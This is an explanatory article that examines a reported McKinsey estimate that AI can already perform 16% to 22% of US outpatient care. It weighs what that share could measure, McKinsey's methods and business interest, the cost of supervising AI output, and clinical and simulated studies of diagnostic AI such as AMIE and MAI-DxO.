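# McKinsey's 2026 estimate that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care

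## The report and what is known about it

McKinsey & Company is a management consulting firm that advises companies and governments and publishes research on the industries it serves. In the week of September 28, 2026, it issued a report on what artificial intelligence can do in American healthcare. Landi (2026) summarised the report in one sentence in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare on October 2, writing that McKinsey asserts that "AI already can perform 16% to 22% of U.S. outpatient care". Outpatient care is care without admission to a hospital, such as office visits, clinic visits, telehealth and same-day procedures. The sentence introduced an article about physician groups' anger at Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for praising medical AI.

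The figure is known only through that summary, which doesn't give the report's title, authors or stated purpose. The one candidate on McKinsey's website is "The AI-powered future of care", an undated article on the firm's *Insights on Healthcare* page. It is listed second among the most recent publications, directly below one from November 11, 2026. Its position and subject would both fit a report released in late September, but the listing doesn't mention 16% or 22%, and McKinsey publishes a great deal about AI in healthcare, so the match is a guess. If the guess is right, the firm's own blurb is much milder than the percentage. In it, McKinsey predicts better care that is easier to get, with changes to staffing, payment and the number of patients, but does not expect AI to replace clinicians.

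As reported second-hand, the claim covers only outpatient care. That excludes medical work such as intensive care, operations that require a hospital stay and most births, as well as broader healthcare work such as hospital nursing, nursing homes and billing offices. "AI can do a fifth of medicine" would therefore be a misquotation. "Already" makes this a claim about the technology of autumn 2026, not a forecast. "Perform" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI handles some visits from start to finish, or that it does part of the work in a great many visits, and the verb may be Landi's rather than McKinsey's.

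### How much care that is

Federal agencies count different types of outpatient care separately. The largest category is visits to doctors' offices. The National Center for Health Statistics estimated that there were about 1.0 billion of these in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, or a little over three per US resident. The estimate excludes visits to hospital outpatient departments and emergency visits after which the patient goes home, though both are outpatient care.

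Chronic conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, are the most common major reason for an office visit. New problems and preventive care make up most of the rest, with smaller shares for injuries and for appointments before or after surgery. This mix matters for any claim about a share of care, because renewing a stable patient's blood pressure prescription and working out why someone has new chest pain each count as one visit.

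On a base of 1.0 billion visits a year, 16% would be 160 million visits and 22% would be 220 million, or between 640,000 and 880,000 a day over roughly 250 working days. These figures are only an illustration, since nothing in Landi's summary shows that McKinsey was counting visits. The base is also uncertain, because the center's estimate for 2018 was about 860 million. That is a difference of some 140 million between consecutive years, nearly as large as the 160 million figure.

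Spending on outpatient care is harder to measure because the national health accounts have no separate category for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which keeps the accounts, put total US health spending at $4.9 trillion in 2023. About 20% of it went to "physician and clinical services", the closest category. This includes fees that independent doctors charge for treating people in hospital beds, but excludes the outpatient clinics that hospitals run. The accounts count those clinics under hospital care, which also includes overnight stays and makes up about 31% of the total. A fifth of national spending is therefore only a rough estimate of the sector's size.

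The sector is also where McKinsey expects money to go. Patel and Singhal (2026), in *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, the firm's yearly forecast of the industry's finances, project that earnings at ambulatory surgery centers, which do same-day operations, will grow 6.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. Their figure for hospitals is 3.7%. (Earnings here means EBITDA, profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.)

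### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey sells advice to hospitals, insurers and technology firms, the organisations that would have to install clinical AI, pay for its use or build it. The firm sorts its healthcare publications under headings for each of these groups. In one article, it tells the chief executives of health systems that their organisations "aren't short on AI, they're short on impact from AI". It recommends a transformation led by the chief executive, the kind of project for which hospitals hire consultants.

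McKinsey also expects earnings from consulting, its own business, to grow. Patel and Singhal place consulting within healthcare services and technology, a group they project will earn $123 billion in 2030. They expect consulting earnings to grow 5% to 10% a year until then, and earnings from software and data analytics to grow more than 10% a year.

None of this means the 16% to 22% estimate is wrong. McKinsey would soon lose hospital clients if it misled executives about their own clinics, and it has access to operating data that most academic researchers lack. Still, a high estimate is good for its business because it makes clients think they are falling behind. Readers therefore have reason to want to see the method before relying on the result, as they would with a drug company's estimate of how many people need its drug.

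### The problem McKinsey wants AI to solve

McKinsey's 2026 writing on healthcare starts with the sector's falling productivity. According to Patel and Singhal, productivity in healthcare delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while in the wider private economy it grew by 2% a year. Over the six years, that amounts to a fall of about 6% in healthcare delivery and a rise of nearly 13% in the private economy. From 2000 to 2025, national health spending per person rose to about 3.5 times its starting level, while healthy life expectancy increased by eight months.

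Patel and Singhal take the productivity figure from a Bureau of Labor Statistics series on labour productivity in private community hospitals. Hospitals run outpatient clinics, but the series is weak evidence about independent family practices or telehealth companies, and it cannot show whether an office visit takes more labour than it did in 2019.

In *The real future of work in healthcare*, an article from July 2026, McKinsey argues that patients' access to care has not improved in proportion to hiring, and that the main constraint is how organisations arrange the work. The firm calls this a productivity crisis that neither more staff nor more technology will solve alone. It wants providers to redesign jobs and processes around AI. For instance, software agents would guide patients through scheduling, referrals, clinical steps and bills, and human specialists would handle the complicated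 cases.

In that article, McKinsey reports productivity gains of up to 40% in revenue cycle management, which means billing and collecting payment. It bases this figure on "our experience", meaning its work with clients. More efficient billing saves a hospital money, but it frees clinicians to see more patients only if they were doing the billing.

The other half of the argument is a shortage of primary care. The McKinsey Health Institute, the firm's non-profit-style research arm on public health, worked with the West Health Institute on a model that compares demand for primary care visits in the US with the number clinicians can provide. When demand exceeds capacity, patients face long waits or practices that take no new patients. For anyone who sees the problem this way, the obvious next step is to estimate the share of outpatient care that AI could take on, because visits that need less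 of a clinician's time leave room for more visits.

### Ability, use and who approves the decision

Technical potential is the share of work that existing technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Adoption is the share that technology does in practice. Landi's word "can" describes potential, so the statement could be true whether AI performs 20% of outpatient care or almost none.

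McKinsey has estimated AI's potential in healthcare before. In 2023, as Healthcare Dive reported, researchers from McKinsey and Harvard estimated that AI could save the US up to $360 billion a year if the industry adopted it more widely, which the news outlet called "a big 'if'". The researchers, who included the McKinsey consultant Zemmel and the Harvard economist Cutler, were studying whether AI could make healthcare more productive. They attributed its low uptake at the time to distrust among patients and doctors, incompatible data formats and misaligned financial incentives. Better diagnosis by AI might reduce some of the distrust, but it would not remove the other obstacles.

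Open Minds' *50% Of Health Care Organizations Have Implemented Generative AI Tools* reports a McKinsey survey in which the share of healthcare organisations that had implemented generative AI rose from 25% in late 2023 to 47% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Only 1% had no plans to pursue it. The 50% is a share of organisations, so it cannot be compared directly with the 16% to 22%, which is a share of outpatient care. A hospital chain that drafts a few letters with a chatbot counts as much in the survey as one that uses AI in every clinic.

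In a review of the field produced with the American Medical Association, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) describes the same gap between what AI can do and how much it is used. It found that AI worked at a specialist's level on narrow, well-defined tasks, but that measurable effects in real care were concentrated in a few settings. The successful projects had fitted the system into clinicians' existing work, tested it under real conditions and kept monitoring it afterwards. Patel and Singhal forecast that productivity gains and technology-enabled redesign will together add at most one percentage point to the profit margins of hospitals and other providers, assuming that managers act. That is a modest return if AI is really ready to take over a fifth of outpatient care, although profit margins and shares of care are different measures.

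Care is supervised when AI does part of the work and a clinician approves the result, and autonomous when AI makes and carries out a clinical decision without a clinician approving it first. For example, a program that drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to check provides supervised care. A program that renews a prescription by itself provides autonomous care, even if a doctor reviews a sample of its renewals at the end of the month.

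Most of the uses that McKinsey describes elsewhere are supervised. McKinsey's *The coming evolution of healthcare AI toward a modular architecture* describes a large Californian health system that saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation over 15 months with ambient AI, software that listens to a visit and writes the notes. That is roughly the work of six full-time staff, each working 40 hours a week, over the same period. In the same publication, the firm calls human oversight of clinical AI "essential".

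Others in the industry want AI to do more. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported from a health technology conference in November that experts expect AI either to let primary care doctors manage more patients or to replace them. An executive from a wearable device maker spoke there of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". Earlier that month Oura, which sells smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, had announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company.

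Landi's sentence could refer to either supervised or autonomous care. If McKinsey meant supervised care, the figure could be correct even if a clinician still approves every decision, and the gain would depend on how long the checking takes. If it meant autonomous care, then on the illustrative count above, at least 160 million office visits a year could go ahead without a clinician approving the decisions beforehand.

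## What the percentage counts and how such estimates are made

Outpatient care has no single natural unit, so McKinsey must have counted something that stands for it, such as encounters, clinician hours, tasks or spending. Landi does not identify the unit, the data or the people who judged what AI can do, and does not explain why the estimate is a range. The estimate could therefore be read in several ways, which imply quite different roles for AI in a clinic.

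### Readings that fit the sentence

An encounter is one contact between a patient and a clinician, from complaint to decision. If McKinsey counted encounters, it is claiming that AI could handle roughly one in five from start to finish. Analysts could produce such a figure by sorting insurance claims by diagnosis, asking physicians which kinds of cases AI can manage, and adding up the visits for those cases.

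If McKinsey counted clinician hours, AI could account for a fifth of them by writing notes, drafting replies to patients' messages and summarising old records, without completing a single encounter. The share would also depend on whose hours McKinsey counted. Including receptionists would probably raise it, since booking appointments is easier to automate than examining a patient.

Analysts who count tasks list what people do in outpatient care and calculate the fraction that AI can do. Unless they weight the tasks, filling in a form counts as much as taking a biopsy. If they measure the share of spending instead, the most expensive care counts most, so same-day surgery would weigh heavily. AI does little of the cutting and stitching, so the same technology would probably score lower by this measure.

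Whatever unit they count, the analysts also need to define "can perform". More visits will qualify if the AI can be supervised than if it must work autonomously, so two careful analysts with the same data could publish very different percentages.

The gap between 16% and 22% has several possible explanations. McKinsey may have consulted cautious and optimistic experts, or used the autonomous standard for the lower figure and the supervised standard for the higher one. The two figures might also come from different datasets, or from narrower and wider definitions of outpatient care.

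### One clinic, several percentages

A made-up clinic shows how much the unit matters. Of its 100 visits a week, 40 take ten minutes each and 60 take 25 minutes each. The short visits total 400 minutes and the long ones 1,500, so the clinicians work 1,900 minutes a week.

Suppose the clinic buys an AI system that fully handles 20 of the short visits. The AI then performs 20% of visits but saves only 200 minutes, or 10.5% of the clinicians' time.

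If the clinic instead buys an AI system that cuts four minutes of paperwork from every visit but performs no whole visits, it saves 400 minutes, or 21% of clinician time.

Two more assumptions extend the example to tasks and money. The first is that every visit consists of five equally weighted tasks (asking about the problem, examining the patient, deciding, explaining and writing up), and that the four minutes of paperwork make up the entire write-up. The second is that the clinic charges $100 for a short visit and $180 for a long one, for a total of $14,800.

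| Unit of the share | AI handles 20 short visits | AI does the paperwork in all 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20% | 0% |
| Clinician time | 10.5% | 21% |
| Tasks | 20% | 20% |
| Fees for visits AI handles in full | 13.5% | 0% |

A task count can be the same for a clinic where a fifth of the patients never deal with a clinician and for one where every patient does.

A larger share of visits doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in capacity either. The first system frees 200 minutes, enough for ten more visits at the average length of 19 minutes. The second frees 400 minutes, enough for 21 more visits, or 26 if the AI also does the paperwork for the new visits. A clinic with a long waiting list might therefore prefer the paperwork system, although it wouldn't help someone who wants care at midnight, when no clinician is on duty.

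At this clinic, McKinsey's range would mean 16 to 22 visits or 304 to 418 minutes. The paperwork system falls within the range for time, so "AI can perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care" could accurately describe software that treats no patients.

### How McKinsey reached 57% of US work hours

McKinsey has published its method for a similar but much broader estimate. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a November report from the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. The method is an example of how analysts can turn judgements about technology into a percentage of work, but Landi's summary does not show that McKinsey used it for outpatient care.

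Yee and colleagues first split about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using databases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET, a US catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

They then listed the capabilities and the level of human proficiency that each activity requires, based on how people do the work now. The capabilities are cognitive (such as language and logical reasoning), social and emotional, or physical. McKinsey has worked this way for years. *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a slide deck from June 2017, presented the same structure of about 800 occupations and 2,000 activities, with health practitioners among the examples. The capabilities it listed included fine motor skills and sensing other people's emotions, both of which matter in a physical examination.

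Yee and colleagues then used expert estimates to compare the proficiency each activity requires with what existing technology can do. They included technology that developers had demonstrated only in a laboratory. That is reasonable for an estimate of technical potential, but it means that some of the 57% depends on technology that nobody can buy yet.

The last step was to weight the activities by the hours people spend on them. For example, a hypothetical medical assistant might work 40 hours a week and spend 12 of them on scheduling and records. If the experts judge that technology can do those 12 hours and nothing else in the job, the occupation scores 30%. An occupation with three million full-time workers counts three times as much in the national average as one with a million. The result is a share of paid hours, so it leaves out unpaid work, such as a daughter sorting her father's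 pills.

Yee and colleagues divided the 57% between robots and agents, assigning hours to robots if the activity needs physical capabilities and to agents if it doesn't. Non-physical activities take up 65% of US work hours, and the researchers judged about two-thirds of that time automatable, or 44 of the 57 points. Physical activities take up the other 35%, and they judged a little over a third of that time automatable, which accounts for the remaining 13 points.

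Yee and colleagues use "agents" more broadly than most writing about AI, where the word refers to systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Their definition covers any machine that automates non-physical work, including software with no AI in it, such as a program that sends appointment reminders. Quoting the 44% as the share of work that AI can do therefore overstates what the researchers found.

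The 57% is also the lower of two results. It comes from the "late scenario" of expert estimates, and the "early scenario" gives 65%. A European edition of McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, which covers ten countries, also uses the late scenario for its main figure. The range from 57% to 65% comes from differences in expert judgement about what technology can already do, and such differences are one possible explanation for the range of 16% to 22%.

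Yee and colleagues say the 57% is a measure of technical potential, not a forecast of job losses. At the midpoint of their adoption scenarios, employers automate about 27% of current work hours by 2030, less than half of what the researchers think is already possible.

### The healthcare results

Yee and colleagues project that employers will automate 20% of current work hours in healthcare by 2030, the lowest share of any sector. Manufacturing has the highest, at 31%.

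That 20% falls within the range of 16% to 22%, but this could easily be a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 20% is a projection of adoption in 2030, whereas Landi's sentence is about what AI can do already. The projection covers all of healthcare and social assistance, including hospitals, and it counts robots as well as software. It is also a share of everyone's paid hours, including those of hospital cleaners and billing clerks as well as doctors.

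Yee and colleagues value the automated hours in healthcare at $351 billion a year, out of $2.9 trillion for the whole economy. To get this figure, they multiplied the hours in each occupation by the share they expect employers to automate and by the occupation's wages. Software would account for 77% of the healthcare value, or about $270 billion, and robots for the rest. The researchers did not subtract the cost of buying and running the machines, so the $351 billion is not a saving. They also left out the value of anything useful that staff might do with the freed time.

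Healthcare scores low largely because much of it is physical or personal. Yee and colleagues place registered nurses and psychologists among the occupations in which people will continue to do most of the work. Workers in that group spend about half their hours on physical activity that current technology cannot replicate. Yee and colleagues expect medical assistants and receptionists to share their work with both software and robots. Most outpatient clinics employ people from several of these occupations, so a single percentage for outpatient care averages over very different jobs.

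The report also lists healthcare workflows, meaning sequences of activities that lead to a result, that companies could redesign around AI. They include patient intake and triage, interpreting lab results, extracting information from medical charts, and reviewing requests for prior authorization, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay. Some of this work is clinical and some is office work, so the size of an estimate of outpatient care would depend on whether it included all of it or only the clinical part.

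### Counting visits and dollars

The McKinsey Health Institute counted visits in another model, a model of primary care shortages that it built with West Health. *Primary care, reimagined*, the technical appendix, describes how the institute calculates capacity by multiplying the number of full-time clinicians by the number of visits each provides in a year. For example, the institute assumes that 112,000 family doctors in 2025 each provide 15 visits a day, or about 3,900 a year, for a total of 437 million. Including internists, geriatricians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the total is roughly 1.05 billion.

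In the model, AI is administrative software that gives clinicians time for more patients, and clinicians still perform all the visits counted. The institute puts the gain from current tools at one extra visit per clinician per day and the theoretical maximum at eight. The maximum assumes a ten-hour day, with 7.5 hours of half-hour visits and 2.5 hours of other work. Citing research on physicians' time use, the institute treats 30% of visit time and 85% of the other time as administrative. If software did all of that administrative work, it would free a little over four hours, enough for eight more half-hour visits.

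The result depends heavily on the inputs. If 28% of clinicians use the software and each gains one visit a day, primary care gains about 23 million visits a year, or 2%. If 90% use it and each gains eight visits a day, the gain is about 600 million visits a year, or 57%. The institute's text gives 28% as the minimum rate of use, but its table of inputs starts at zero. For comparison, the institute expects the number of nurse practitioners in primary care to double by 2050, from 76,000 to 152,000. At its assumed 3,400 visits each, that would add about 258 million visits, eleven times as many as the software adds under the lower inputs.

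Every estimate of this type must count either the care people receive or the care they need, and the institute is also explicit about this choice. In its estimate of demand, it adds the visits that would take place if clinicians treated 90% of adults with certain conditions, many of whom are undiagnosed today. AI that can perform 20% of today's visits can perform a smaller share of that larger total, unless it is equally good at treating the people clinicians currently miss.

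An older McKinsey estimate measured potential savings in dollars. In *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* (2023), Sahni, Stein and colleagues estimated that wider use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending. Their work produced the figure of $360 billion a year. According to Healthcare Brew's *Existing AI technology could save healthcare $360b annually* (2023), the researchers considered only existing technologies and thought the savings were attainable within five years without any loss of quality or access.

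The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the technology of early 2023, but it shows how much a savings figure can differ from a share of work. Administration makes up nearly 25% of US health spending, according to an earlier estimate that Sahni and colleagues cite. Saving 10% of all spending through administration alone would require cutting administrative costs by 40%. A cut that size might involve very little medical care, and an analyst counting encounters would miss it.

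Physician and clinical services are about 20% of national health spending. If AI took over 16% to 22% of that care and payments fell in proportion, the saving would be 3% to 4% of the national total, before subtracting the cost of the AI. That is below the range Sahni and colleagues gave in their 2023 paper, but the two estimates don't conflict, because the paper covered all of healthcare.

### Can someone separate the tasks from the visit?

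Task-based estimates divide a job into activities as if an employer could hand over each one separately. But the activities in a medical visit overlap. A doctor who asks about alcohol while examining a sore stomach may notice that the patient hesitates, and order a different test. If software has already taken the history, the doctor either misses the hesitation or asks the question again and loses the minutes that the analyst counted as saved.

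According to Yee and colleagues at McKinsey, nearly 90% of companies have invested in AI, but fewer than 40% report measurable gains. They suggest that many projects are still trials, or that companies are applying AI to single tasks within processes designed before AI existed. In healthcare, McKinsey warns that the rush to buy single-purpose tools has fragmented organisations' AI and created "new operational friction". If that is right, adding up the tasks AI can do will overstate what a clinic gains by automating them one at a time.

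The number of radiologists has grown even though reading a scan looks like a task that software could take over entirely. Yee and colleagues report that the number in the US rose by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on images. The researchers say AI made radiologists more accurate and efficient and left them more time for complex decisions and patients. Growing demand for scans could produce the same pattern, so the case doesn't prove that reading scans is inseparable from the rest of a radiologist's job. But it does show that the share of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how many people the job will need.

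The defence of counting tasks separately is that clinics already separate them every day. A medical assistant takes the patient's blood pressure, a technician draws the blood, and a pharmacist explains the pills. The McKinsey Health Institute estimates that sharing work within a team in this way lets a physician see about two more patients a day, twice the gain it estimates for current AI tools. But it also notes that to share work this way, a practice has to hire or train assistants and nurses to coordinate the care. I would therefore read a task-based figure as an estimate of what a redesigned clinic could do, and as an overestimate for a clinic that only installs the software.

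The objection has less force if McKinsey counted whole encounters, since an AI that handles a visit from start to finish doesn't need a clinician for part of it. But someone still has to pick out the suitable visits in advance, and a sore throat may turn out to be something worse. The clinicians' remaining work also gets harder. In the made-up clinic, once AI takes 20 of the short visits, the clinicians' average visit rises from 19 minutes to just over 21.

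### Do expert ratings track performance?

*Agents, robots, and us* relied on expert estimates of what AI can do. A capability such as logical reasoning is quite abstract, so a good rating for it does not show that a system can do a narrower task, such as working out why a particular 70-year-old on nine drugs feels dizzy.

DiMe found that AI systems perform best when they retrieve, classify or summarise information, and less reliably when a task requires clinical judgement under uncertainty. A single ten-minute visit can involve both kinds of work, so an analyst who rates the whole visit by its easier parts will overestimate the share of care AI can perform.

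Ratings can also be too low because they go out of date. The 57% figure uses 2024 work hours and technical potential, and Yee and colleagues recommend regular updates. An analyst who used ratings that old to say what AI can "already" do in September 2026 would miss nearly two years of progress.

The best argument for using expert ratings is that they can cover every activity. Nobody has tested AI on 2,000 work activities, and nobody is likely to, but experts can rate all of them on one scale. The researchers can also publish a cautious and an optimistic result so that readers see how far the experts disagree. Errors on individual activities should tend to cancel out across a long list, but only if the errors are independent. If most of the experts formed their views from the same impressive demonstrations, their ratings will all be too high, and readers will not be able to tell this from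 the gap between the two results.

The coverage argument is weaker for outpatient care than for the whole economy, because a fairly small number of complaints and chronic conditions account for much of the work, and researchers have run trials of medical AI on some of them. McKinsey could have checked its experts' ratings against those results. Whether it did is one of the most useful things a reader could learn from the full report.

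McKinsey may have used a language model, rather than people, to judge which outpatient visits AI can handle. In a separate part of their report, on skills, Yee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to match skills with activities, across about 3.4 million combinations. They first built a template of 1,000 entries by hand for the model to follow, then checked samples of its output and revised their instructions until the results were consistent. This is sensible for a job too large for human raters. If McKinsey used a language model to judge the visits, though, readers would want to know how often physicians agreed with it.

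### What does it cost to check the work?

In supervised care, a clinician has to read what the AI produces, which reduces the time saved. The paperwork system in the made-up clinic saves four minutes per visit, or 21% of clinician time, which is near the top of McKinsey's range. If the clinician spends one minute checking each note, the saving falls to 16%, the bottom of the range. With two minutes of checking it is 10.5%, and with four it is zero.

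Yee and colleagues write that people will still have to guide, supervise and verify even in the occupations that are easiest to automate, and they note that companies are already hiring people to validate AI output. But the 57% is the share of hours that technology could take over, and the researchers don't estimate how many hours supervision would add.

The McKinsey Health Institute's figures give a rough idea of how much less time software can save in practice than it potentially could. The institute's estimate of one extra visit a day amounts to half an hour, about an eighth of the four hours of administrative work it thinks software could remove in theory. Most of the gap may exist because current tools write notes but don't handle other paperwork, and some is probably time spent checking their output. Even the half hour may be too high, because the institute's sources include material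 from Nuance and Microsoft, which sell this kind of software.

Checking will probably take little time in many cases. Reading a note is faster than writing one. Clinicians presumably had to check the notes in the practices behind the one-visit figure, so that gain should already account for the time spent checking. Senior doctors who supervise trainees look closely at the risky cases and skim the rest rather than repeating every examination.

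Supervision works when the supervisor can tell which cases are risky. A trainee facing a case beyond their ability will often hesitate or ask for help, while AI software can present a wrong plan as confidently as a right one. Rare errors are especially hard to catch because clinicians stop reading carefully after seeing many good notes. If one note in 200 contains a serious mistake, a quick check will miss it, and checking every note slowly enough to find it uses up the savings.

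An estimate of technical potential can be correct without accounting for checking time or error rates, but a clinic manager needs that information. If the 16% to 22% refers to supervised care, the manager needs to know how many minutes of checking McKinsey allowed for. If it refers to autonomous care, the manager needs to know how often the AI makes a mistake with a patient when no clinician looks first.

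## What clinical studies show AI can do in outpatient care

Error rates have to come from clinical studies. In a simulated study, researchers test AI on written cases or on actors playing patients. In a prospective clinical study, they set the plan in advance and then follow real patients as they receive care. Simulated studies are cheaper, and a wrong answer can't harm a patient, but they leave out much of what happens in a clinic.

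An outpatient visit can involve taking a history, examining the patient, diagnosing the problem, choosing a treatment, carrying out a procedure and following up. AI performs a whole visit only if it does every part that the visit needs. The evidence is strongest for history-taking and diagnosis. There is less for treatment and follow-up, and very little for examinations and procedures.

### Taking a history

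*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical chatbot called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with real patients from April to November 2025. The patients were seen at a Boston primary care practice that belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital. Google built AMIE on its general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without any extra medical training.

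One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an appointment for an urgent but non-emergency problem. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, summarised what it had gathered so that they could correct it, and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Every patient used AMIE, so there was no control group. The study mainly tested whether the arrangement was safe and workable.

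A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing. These supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if the patient asked, or if they saw a danger to the patient or someone else, serious distress over the AI, or potential for clinical harm. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke to patients three times, twice to clear up a question about a possible emergency and once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come.

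None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that serious problems are rare. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no stops in 100. Three percent of the 160 million annual office visits in the earlier illustration would be 4.8 million visits.

AMIE took good histories. Physicians who reviewed the transcripts of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor rated the past medical history as inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. The clinic's doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Doctors who had read the material completed 44 surveys. In 75% of these, they rated it as helpful preparation, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit. In another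 16, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read it, partly because research staff had to email the transcripts by hand.

The study also shows how hard it is to identify suitable visits in advance. The researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and the clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Yet two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted help with something other than the complaint on the schedule, one with a concern involving pregnancy and the other with one involving mental health. Both patients left the trial and people took over. An autonomous system would have to detect the change and hand the patient over by itself.

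Google later used its health app to run a randomised study of visit preparation, from November 2025 to May 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of a purpose-built agent with a chatbot that had only minimal instructions. Every participant used some kind of AI, so the study can show which kind prepares patients better, but not whether AI prepares them better than a nurse's questions or a paper form.

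### Diagnosing real patients

Three physicians checked AMIE's diagnoses by reading each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settling on a final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues found that this diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 75%, and in the top seven in 90%.

The 90% figure is relevant to a doctor preparing for a visit, who can use a list of possible diagnoses to decide what to ask and examine. For autonomous care, the 56% figure is more relevant, since treatment usually has to start from one diagnosis. It is still only a rough guide, because several diagnoses may call for the same treatment, and a wrong first guess about a cough that clears up in a week does little harm.

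There is no matching percentage for the clinic's doctors, because the final diagnosis came partly from their own notes. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed it. Panels of three physicians rated both sides' diagnosis lists and management plans without knowing which came from AMIE. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). With 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the other ratings, so it doesn't prove that AMIE and the doctors were equally good.

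The doctors could also examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. Brodeur and colleagues think this explains some of AMIE's weakness on cost, since a system with less information has reason to consider more possibilities and order more tests. That is plausible, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and nobody has yet shown that access to records would close the gap.

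AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, but higher confidence did not mean a more accurate diagnosis. A clinic therefore couldn't use AMIE's confidence to decide which cases need a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors' confidence is also unrelated to their accuracy. But doctors can examine the patient and order a test when they are unsure.

### Diagnosing difficult cases in a simulation

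Microsoft's results favor AI much more strongly. On October 22, 2026, the company published a study of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

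MAI-DxO works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It selects questions, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. Most medical AI instead receives all the symptoms, results and scans at once.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes the simulation in detail. Each hard case opens with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and a bleeding swelling beside her tonsil. The physician or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only on request. If the physician or AI orders a test that isn't in the file, this model makes up a result that fits the case.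 A second model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four counts as correct if the treatment would stay much the same.

MAI-DxO is one language model playing the roles of five doctors: ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging the leading diagnosis, objecting to expensive tests that would reveal little, and checking the others' work. In the 2025 version, this panel mainly reduced costs. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% alone, at an estimated $7,850 in tests and visits per case, and 79.9% with the panel, at $2,397. The physicians in that version scored 20%, at $2,963.

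The physicians scored lower partly because of the test conditions. In the *Science* study, access to references raised their score from 22% to 36%, and doctors in practice can also phone a colleague or refer the patient. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. Still, phoning colleagues probably wouldn't close the remaining 47-point gap.

### How far the simulated results carry over

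A system that can solve the journal's cases almost certainly has enough medical knowledge to recognise an ear infection. Rare diseases also tend to appear first in outpatient clinics, where doctors can miss them for years. MAI-DxO's results are therefore good evidence that AI can offer a useful second opinion on a puzzling patient.

The journal's cases are weaker evidence about ordinary visits because they were chosen for being worth solving. Each has a definite answer, so it makes sense to keep looking until it is found. Many outpatients have a known condition whose treatment needs adjusting, or a complaint that will go away before anyone can diagnose it. The hard part of caring for these patients is often deciding not to investigate.

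Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a new headache has a brain tumour. A system that catches every tumour, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other patients, will send about 50 people for unnecessary scans for each tumour it finds. Accuracy on 304 cases that all have something to find doesn't measure these false alarms. AMIE's lower ratings for cost and practicality in Boston suggest that they may be a real problem.

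The simulation also describes physical examination findings in words, so a player who asks about the throat is told what a doctor saw. In a clinic, someone has to examine the throat and may not see it clearly.

Emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but the patients are sicker, and the doctor has to rule out immediate dangers and decide who needs a hospital bed. A family doctor can often wait and ask the patient to come back in a few days if the pain is still there. Simulations don't include these return visits.

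Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess also tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of real emergency patients. At triage, when patients are first sorted on arrival, the model gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for physicians. It worked from text alone, without images or sight of the patient. Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on this study and the AMIE one, told Narang (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that the model still performs well on real clinical data, but that this doesn't mean deploying it would make a difference to patients' care.

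In a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard, large language models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Doctors need that list early in a visit, when they have little information.

Other simulations are closer to a family doctor's work. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. It, too, calls for prospective studies in working clinics.

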